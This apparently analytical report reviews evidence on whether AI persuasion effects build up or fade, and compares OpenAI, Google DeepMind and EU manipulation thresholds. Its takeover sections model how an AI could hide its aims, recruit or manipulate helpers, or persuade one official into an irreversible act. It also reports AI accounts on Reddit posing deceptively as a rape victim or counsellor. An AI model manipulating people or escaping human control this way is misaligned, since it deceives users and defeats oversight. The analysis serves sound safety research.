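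There is no clear evidence yet that the small effects of everyday chatbot use build up over time. For that to happen, each new exposure has to add more than people lose between exposures, and the total depends heavily on how the effects fade. Suppose someone reads one slanted summary a week and each has the same immediate effect. If that effect has a half-life of 22 days, the rate that would fit the one-month political results, the total levels off at about five times the effect of one summary. If 15 percent of each effect is permanent and the rest has a half-life of 17 days, the total reaches about 11 times the effect of one summary after a year and keeps rising.

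Both calculations are generous because they assume that the fiftieth summary moves the reader as much as the first. People who have already heard an argument, or who already mostly accept a position, have less room to move. Readers also see material that slants the other way. Kalla's experiment comes closer than the Yale study to testing compounding, because participants had the chatbot for eight weeks. The total effect was tiny, but the experiment tested arguments against a view that people already held. Summaries of an unfamiliar event may give readers their first opinion of it, which could be easier to shape.

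Biased help with a task seems to influence people more than reading biased text. *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes a study in *Science Advances* in which about 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views moved towards the AI's position, and the shift was larger than when similar suggestions appeared as static text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

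That last result seems to conflict with the finding that disclosure weakens persuasion, but the situations differ. Someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can argue back or ignore it. When people use a biased assistant to write an essay, they are busy making the case and may be persuaded partly by their own words. If so, writing help would be a more promising route for unnoticed influence than political conversation, especially since people use chatbots far more willingly for writing than for debate. The eight-week experiment would be worth repeating with a biased writing assistant.

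### How ChatGPT answers its own users

The slant in commercial chatbots appears to be small, and it doesn't push everyone in the same direction. Princeton researchers measured ChatGPT's slant just before the American midterm elections of November 2026 (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

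When memory was on, ChatGPT's answers shifted 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. This time participants named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. The lean towards the user's own party was 0.08 standard deviations, similar to before but no longer statistically significant. Both sets of results are preliminary.

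The audits measured chatbot answers, not whether anyone's beliefs changed. Still, they suggest that everyday influence may look quite different from the influence in persuasion experiments. Kalla's chatbot argued against its users, whereas ChatGPT leaned slightly towards their views. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with people would do little to change their minds, but it might help their existing views survive arguments from elsewhere. An experiment that measures only changes in belief would miss this effect.

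### The argument from missing effects

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli argues that the effects of AI persuasion are not showing up in the world, as they should be if AI persuades people as well as experiments suggest and anyone can buy access to it. Tadepalli accepts that frontier models out-persuade skilled humans in experiments, but thinks experiments make persuasion easier because participants have volunteered their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

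Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is the easy part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

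Neither of them disputes the laboratory results, and neither does Kalla, who has produced some of those results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. The disagreement is over how often such conversations would happen if nobody paid for them.

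An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), treated persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message and then accept it. Simon reports the study's estimate that, once the expense of reaching people is included, chatbots cost between $48 and $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though running the model costs very little, because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

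Tadepalli's real-world evidence varies in quality and comes mainly from the 2026 midterms. The most relevant example is a campaign that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters, that means about 170 replies and between 17 and 34 long exchanges. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 10 points, a typical result in the laboratory, the average shift across all 10,000 would have been 0.17 points. An hour is a demanding standard, since the experimental conversations usually lasted under 15 minutes, but the low reply rate limits the effect under any standard. The figures don't show whether AI did worse than human volunteers sending the same texts.

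He also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans, who spent about 90 percent of it, lost badly. This is little evidence about chatbots, because seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to a chatbot, and a party can lose an election for many reasons even if its advertisements work.

Tadepalli finds the election polls more compelling. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a huge late swing caused by AI, but it can't rule out a small one, because a half-point shift would be undetectable within a four-point polling error. The polls would also already reflect any persuasion that came before them.

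His other main example is foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on groups that had misused its models for such operations, none of the five scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* stresses instead that real influence operations are already using AI, and that attitude changes after talking to AI can last for weeks. Both points are true, but the lasting changes followed conversations that people had agreed to have, while the operations mostly produced posts that people could scroll past.

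### Replies to the sceptics

One experiment outside a survey found that AI changed people's minds, although the way it was run drew heavy criticism. University of Zurich researchers secretly placed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts, which ran on GPT-4o, ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In an OpenAI test that used arguments in the style of the same forum, paid raters had placed GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that controlled tests can understate how persuasive a model is in real discussions.

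This may be partly because the Zurich accounts lied. Some claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has since examined the accounts' tactics. Linch argues that the deception makes the result more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow a university's ethics rules.

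The forum is a special case, however, because its users come to hear counter-arguments. The AI accounts did not have to win their attention, which Simon and Tadepalli both see as a major obstacle to persuasion outside experiments. The result also reflects only what people said at the time, as nobody contacted them again to check whether they still agreed a month later. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the shortage of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. His best guess is that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, in a broad sense that includes building relationships and shaping public debate.

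Low use is a more general possible explanation for the absence of large effects so far. Between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how surveys phrase the question, according to CITP Blog. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, most voters in 2026 had never used a chatbot in a way that could influence their vote. The absence of large effects would then reflect people's habits more than the limits of AI, and habits can change quickly. According to the same post, 65 percent of Americans at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which reach people who never open a chatbot.

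Chatbots may also have effects that nobody can detect. Most people in the product experiment did not notice that a chatbot was steering them, so asking users whether AI has influenced them would not reveal much. Election results and polls combine thousands of influences, which makes the effect of chatbots hard to isolate. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has changed their mind because of an anonymous account, but a person who had would not necessarily know it and would have little reason to announce it. This argument could also be used to excuse the absence of any effect. It is convincing for small effects, but much less so for the dramatic ones that some people predict.

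Random assignment avoids the problem because it can detect influence that users don't notice, so Kalla's experiment is better evidence for the sceptics than anything that happened in the midterms. It is also more relevant to the worry that the company behind a popular chatbot, or someone who had tampered with it, might secretly use it to influence its users. Tadepalli's examples are of outsiders trying to get people's attention. A chatbot that people use every day already has it, but the one in the experiment still had very little effect on users' views of this policy.

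Whether a small effect matters depends on how many people it reaches. A change of one percentage point is trivial in a group of a thousand people, but among 100 million users it would be a million people. A company could apply such an effect to all its users at once and at almost no extra cost, so it is important to distinguish a one-point effect from no effect. To reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 5,000 to 14,000 people in each group, depending on how well their starting views predict their later ones.

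## Whether a takeover would need lasting influence

A shift of one percentage point among millions of chatbot users could decide a close election, but it might do little to help an AI system take control from humans. A takeover could require millions of people to cooperate for years, or just one person to agree for an afternoon. Writers on AI risk have described both possibilities, usually without saying how long people would need to stay persuaded.

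### Persuasion in arguments about takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made persuasion part of the takeover argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 6 describes six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI system that wanted to control the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, social manipulation would be useful for "escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging desired courses of action".

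How long an AI system's influence would need to last depends on what the system used it for. Someone who could release the system from human control would have to agree only once. Supporters would have to stay loyal for as long as the system depended on their help. A government persuaded to adopt a policy would have to stay convinced until it could no longer reverse that policy.

Bostrom judges the abilities relative to those of other agents, so an AI that argued better than most people would have no special advantage if its opponents had equally persuasive AI systems. In his scenario in the same chapter, the system hides its aims while it prepares and acts openly only when humans can no longer stop it. Human helpers matter during the preparation, but their opinions make little difference afterwards.

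A seminar handout from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, breaks the book's argument into premises. One is that an early superintelligence would have the means to take control of any resources on earth, including humans. Persuasion could be one of those means, but so could hacking or new weapons, so the argument doesn't depend on persuasion. Evidence about persuasion is also irrelevant to the separate premises about what such a system would want.

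Later writers have broadened the idea of human help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could recruit human allies through manipulation, threats or sincere promises of good treatment. Only some of this is the kind of persuasion the experiments measure. A person who helps for money need not believe anything new, and may keep helping as long as the payments continue.

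### The case that influence would have to last

While people still run power stations, factories and armies, anyone in charge of a country needs them to keep working. David Hume argued in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers depend on opinion because the governed always outnumber them. On this view, an AI system that gained power through persuasion would lose it when people changed their minds.

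People who agree to something during a conversation also have time to reconsider, and can ask a colleague or hear from someone who wants the opposite. In the British political experiments, AI's effect had shrunk by about 60 percent after a month and about 85 percent after ten months, although nobody had organised a campaign to reverse it. A takeover attempt would presumably meet organised opposition as soon as people noticed it.

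Secret help would have to be even more reliable, because one helper with second thoughts could warn everyone else. If a plan needs 50 people to stay silent for two years, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of speaking out in any given month, the probability that nobody does is about 30 percent. If the monthly chance is one in 50, that probability is practically zero. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a long conspiracy would need far more lasting loyalty than any of the persuasion experiments have found.

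One good reply to this case is that people often cooperate with rulers they don't believe in, because they need the wages, fear punishment or see nobody else resisting. An AI system that already held power could get the same cooperation without persuading anyone. Another good reply is that human cooperation matters only while humans do the essential work. The system would need human help only until machines could run the factories and armies. How long its influence has to last therefore depends partly on how far automation has gone when the takeover attempt begins.

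### The case that one moment could be enough

Some decisions, such as getting vaccinated, have lasting results even if the person has doubts the next day. If an AI system needed one irreversible decision from someone with the authority to make it, the relevant measure would be the conversation's immediate effect on that person's beliefs, which is usually much larger than the effect that remains a month later.

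The influence would still have to last until the decision took effect. An official who can act alone may need to stay persuaded for only an hour, but a decision that requires a written case, a committee and a second signature may take a month. Slow procedures offer some protection against brief persuasion. In the HPV vaccine trial, most of the standard chatbot's effect on parents was gone after 15 days. The protection is weaker if the official keeps talking to the same AI during the delay.

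A few persuaded people could also matter more than a small shift in the average. Suppose, for illustration, that willingness to take some drastic step, scored from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 35 and a standard deviation of 15, and that only people above 80 take the step. Among 10,000 people, about 14 would take it. If a conversation raised everyone's score by 10 points, about 98 would. If that shift had faded to 4 points a month later, about 31 would.

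The number of extra people above the cut-off falls by 80 percent, from 84 to 17, while the average shift falls by only 60 percent. The number willing to act can therefore rise steeply and then fade faster than the average shift. The exact figures depend on the shape of the curve at its extreme end. Little is known about that shape from the experiments, because few participants are there and the researchers mostly report averages.

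Even if few people would agree to a harmful request, an institution's safety depends on how it makes decisions. If each person has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, and any one of 200 people could carry out the request, the chance that at least one agrees is 87 percent. If the request needs the agreement of three particular people, who decide independently, the chance is one in a million. Real colleagues' decisions are not independent, because they hear the same arguments and influence one another, so the protection would be smaller, though it could still be considerable.

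People who refuse can also report the request. If 5 percent of them did, and one report was enough to end the attempt, the system would have about a 17 percent chance of finding a willing person before being reported, however many people it could ask. The argument that a takeover would need only momentary influence is therefore strongest when one person can act alone, quickly and irreversibly, and much weaker when the system has to search for such a person.

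### Renewed contact instead of a lasting effect

An AI system that people use regularly might not need its influence to last, because the system could keep renewing it. A simple calculation shows how this would work, using illustrative numbers close to the immediate effects and one-month retention in the British political experiments.

Suppose that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, that each conversation shifts their view by 10 points, and that 40 percent of any shift survives until the next one. After the first conversation, the person is 10 points from their original view, and a month later they are 4 points from it. The second conversation raises the shift to 14 points, of which 5.6 remain after another month.

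| Conversation | Shift just after it | Shift just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2nd | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| 3rd | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| 4th | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| Long run | 16.7 | 6.7 |

The shift stops growing when each month's loss equals the 10 points that the next conversation adds. If g is the gain from each conversation and r is the share that survives until the next, then

shift just after a conversation = g / (1 − r)

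shift just before the next = r × g / (1 − r)

With g = 10 and r = 0.4, these come to 16.7 and 6.7 points. If the shift fades at a constant percentage rate during the month, it averages about 11 points. So although each conversation loses 60 percent of its effect within a month, the person's view is on average further from where it started than it was just after the first conversation.

The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation shifts belief as much as the first, which may well overstate the effect of later conversations. The next table compares assumptions for a person who starts 70 points away from full agreement. In the "shrinking gap" rows, each conversation closes one seventh of the remaining distance, which is 10 points the first time and less after that. In the weekly rows, the shift fades at the same daily rate as in the monthly rows.

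| Assumption | Long-run shift just after a conversation | Just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, effects add up in full | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Monthly, shrinking gap | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Monthly, each conversation only restores the first shift | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Weekly, effects add up in full | 52.6 | 42.6 |
| Weekly, shrinking gap | 32.7 | 26.5 |

The choice between the first two assumptions hardly matters for monthly contact. Even if later conversations only restored the original 10 points, the shift would never fall below 4. The choice matters a great deal for weekly contact, where the figure of 52.6 points is hard to believe. It implies that someone who strongly opposed a policy would firmly support it after a few months of chats, and nobody has shown anything like this.

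The calculation also depends on the shift fading at a constant rate. The political results fit better if 15 percent of each shift is permanent and the rest has a half-life of 17 days. In that case, if effects added up in full, the total would keep growing with monthly conversations. It would be about 30 points just after the twelfth conversation and about 21 just before the thirteenth.

Field evidence gives reason to doubt that a chatbot could regularly add 10 points in ordinary use. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the total covert effect was only 0.034 standard deviations. If the chatbot had argued once a week and its effects had added up and faded at the rate assumed here, each argument would have moved people by about 0.008 standard deviations, around one forty-fifth of the effect of the single overt conversation in the same experiment. The result does not show whether larger effects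 would add up, but it suggests that each covert contact may have very little effect.

Overt conversations have larger effects, but people can decline them. If a fifth of participants quit after each monthly conversation, only about 9 in 100 would reach the twelfth. The average shift among everyone who started would then be 1.7 points, compared with 16.7 among those who stayed. That would be a poor result for anyone who needed mass support, but for an AI system that needed only a handful of committed helpers, the few who stayed might matter more than the average. People who choose to keep talking may, however, have been sympathetic from the start.

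To find out whether overt effects add up, researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations about the same issue and later survey everyone, including those who quit. Some participants should also hear the other side between conversations.

### Why a lasting shift in a survey would not be enough

Even if every experiment had found that the full change in belief lasted a year, that would not show that AI could persuade people to help with a takeover. People risk nothing by moving a survey slider from 70 to 55, but they could lose their job, go to prison or endanger their family by helping an AI system escape control. The conspiracy, vaccine and election experiments did not ask people to break a serious obligation to others, and ethics committees would be right to reject a study that realistically asked them to.

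The participants also had little reason to resist persuasion, whereas people who guard something valuable may have training and know that others might try to manipulate them. In the disclosure experiment, telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them weakened its effect, and a warning that the chatbot might be trying to take over would probably weaken it more.

In a real conflict, other people would argue back, and regulators, journalists and rival companies might all have their own AI systems. This could matter a lot, because in the experiments that misled people about conspiracy theories, a corrective conversation brought belief below its starting level within minutes. Correction may work less well on someone who has come to trust one AI system more than its critics, a situation that a short experiment cannot reproduce.

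Attitudes also do not reliably lead to action, even when the action is far easier than what a takeover would require. The HPV leaflet raised parents' stated intentions, but none of its American readers clicked the booking link. AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

These objections weaken survey results as evidence that AI could take over, but they do not put an upper limit on its ability to do so. The models in the experiments had a few minutes, knew little about each participant and could not offer money or threaten anyone. An AI system that had worked with the same person for a year would know more about them and have had more time to influence them. It might also get their help without measurably changing their beliefs, if they thought they were following an ordinary instruction from their employer. Lasting changes in survey answers would therefore not be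 enough for a takeover, and it is not clear that a takeover would require them.

### OpenAI's thresholds in 2023 and 2025

AI companies have tried to define how persuasive a model must be before they need extra safeguards. OpenAI did so in the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2023), its plan for tracking dangerous capabilities. The framework graded four risks from low to critical: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

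*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog commentary, discusses OpenAI's definition of the critical level of persuasion, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The definition required action, so a change in how strongly someone rated their belief on a slider would not have met it. It allowed for interactive content but did not specify how long the belief had to last. That makes sense if the worry is a single harmful act, because the person only has to believe until they have acted.

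OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version. It now tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure it.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
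- The harm would not be possible, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI, for example in 2021.
- The harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that nobody could feasibly prevent it from following.

OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but does not specify which criteria they fail. It adds that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and that it will handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

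The fifth criterion is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule about time, but it concerns the harm, not the persuasion. A slow drift in public opinion would probably fail it, because opponents would have time to respond. Persuading one official to do something irreversible could meet it, even if the official changed their mind an hour later. The criterion is therefore a reason to exclude some persuasion risks, but not the whole category.

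The same document still covers part of the takeover concern elsewhere. OpenAI lists "Long-range Autonomy" among the capabilities that need more research before it can track them closely. It defines this as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to cause severe harm, including successful social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access) when the plan requires it. Under this definition, persuasion is one step in a larger plan, so it needs to work only for as long as that step takes.

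Critics objected to the change. The blog commentary accepts that society has to respond to persuasion but argues that OpenAI is still responsible too. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk category. The second version of the framework may not last much longer. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it after its Astra model neared the critical level for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's account of OpenAI's announcement mentions stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, but no plan to bring persuasion back.

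### Google's manipulation level and the EU code

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a harmful manipulation threshold to its safety framework. The current version is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

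This definition covers both belief and behaviour, and the phrase about interactions allows for repeated contact. Google does not require the change to last for any particular time. However, when it recommends how well companies should protect such a model from theft, it argues that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so very costly security would not be justified. This argument is reasonable for mass campaigns, but less convincing if a few quick decisions could do the damage.

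Google places its manipulation threshold under misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. A separate level for misalignment covers models that might undermine human control on their own initiative. Google defines that level by a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to get past basic oversight, without mentioning persuasion. A model that manipulated people for its own ends could fall under both headings, but no threshold describes that combination directly. Google also has lower warning levels for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, and it calls its whole approach to manipulation exploratory.

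In *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025), a Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed tests with human participants. In the procedure described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers measure each person's attitude and randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets material without AI, another talks to a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, and the third talks to a model with such an instruction. The researchers then measure the attitude again, give participants a task that tests their behaviour, and finally debrief them. The published outline does not include contacting participants again later, so the test can detect immediate changes in belief and action but not whether they last.

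European rules also require companies to consider manipulation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks under the code: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also work out scenarios for how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

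The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It also mentions conversations with several turns. This definition best reflects how the need for persistence could vary, because a campaign aimed at a whole population may need lasting influence while one aimed at a decision-maker may not. It does not set a minimum duration for the influence in either case.

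OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework but still has to address harmful manipulation in Europe. It does so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for European and Californian law, which describes the risk mainly as influence operations and election interference. The document sets out three levels of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological and similar weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

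The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes research for governments and does not set a threshold that a company could test a model against.

### What a test for each threshold would measure

| Threshold | Behaviour | Repeated interaction | Duration of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, critical persuasion | Yes, action against one's interests | Interactive content, but not repeated contact | No |
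| OpenAI, 2025 | No persuasion threshold | No persuasion threshold | Only the speed or permanence of the harm |
| OpenAI, European and Californian rules | Yes | No | No |
| Google, 2026 | Yes, together with belief | Yes, "over the course of interactions" | No |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, or belief | Yes, several turns | No |

A test of OpenAI's 2023 level would measure how many people acted against their own interest, such as by giving up real money in a staged game when they had a clear reason to keep it. Researchers would not need to recontact anyone, because they would be measuring the action itself. Since the level referred to "almost anyone", an average effect would not be enough. The test would have to include people who were wary of the model, and nearly all of them would have to give in.

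Testing against Google's threshold calls for several sessions over weeks, with belief and behaviour measured after each. A comparison group would have the same time and resources but no generative AI. This design would show whether the effects accumulate, level off or decline with repeated contact. Recontacting participants a month after the last session would show whether the effects last. A small laboratory effect would still fall far short of severe harm, so Google would also need to estimate how many people a misuser could reach and what those people could do.

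For the EU code, developers could run one test for each target. The test for large populations would need a big sample, ordinary conditions of use and a recontact after months. The test for decision-makers could put people with relevant experience through a realistic exercise that ended with one irreversible choice, and tally what they chose. This second test should also vary the safeguards, for example by requiring a colleague's approval or a day's delay. Developers would then learn how much the safeguards protected people, as well as how persuasive the model was.

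Unlike these tests, OpenAI's preferred method, monitoring after release, can follow real users for months. But it has no control group, so if a user's views change over a year of conversations, OpenAI cannot tell from the logs whether the chatbot caused the change. OpenAI could address this by randomly varying a feature that might influence users, such as how strongly the model argues for its answers, and comparing the groups later. It would need users' informed consent, since the experiment could influence the beliefs it was meant to protect.
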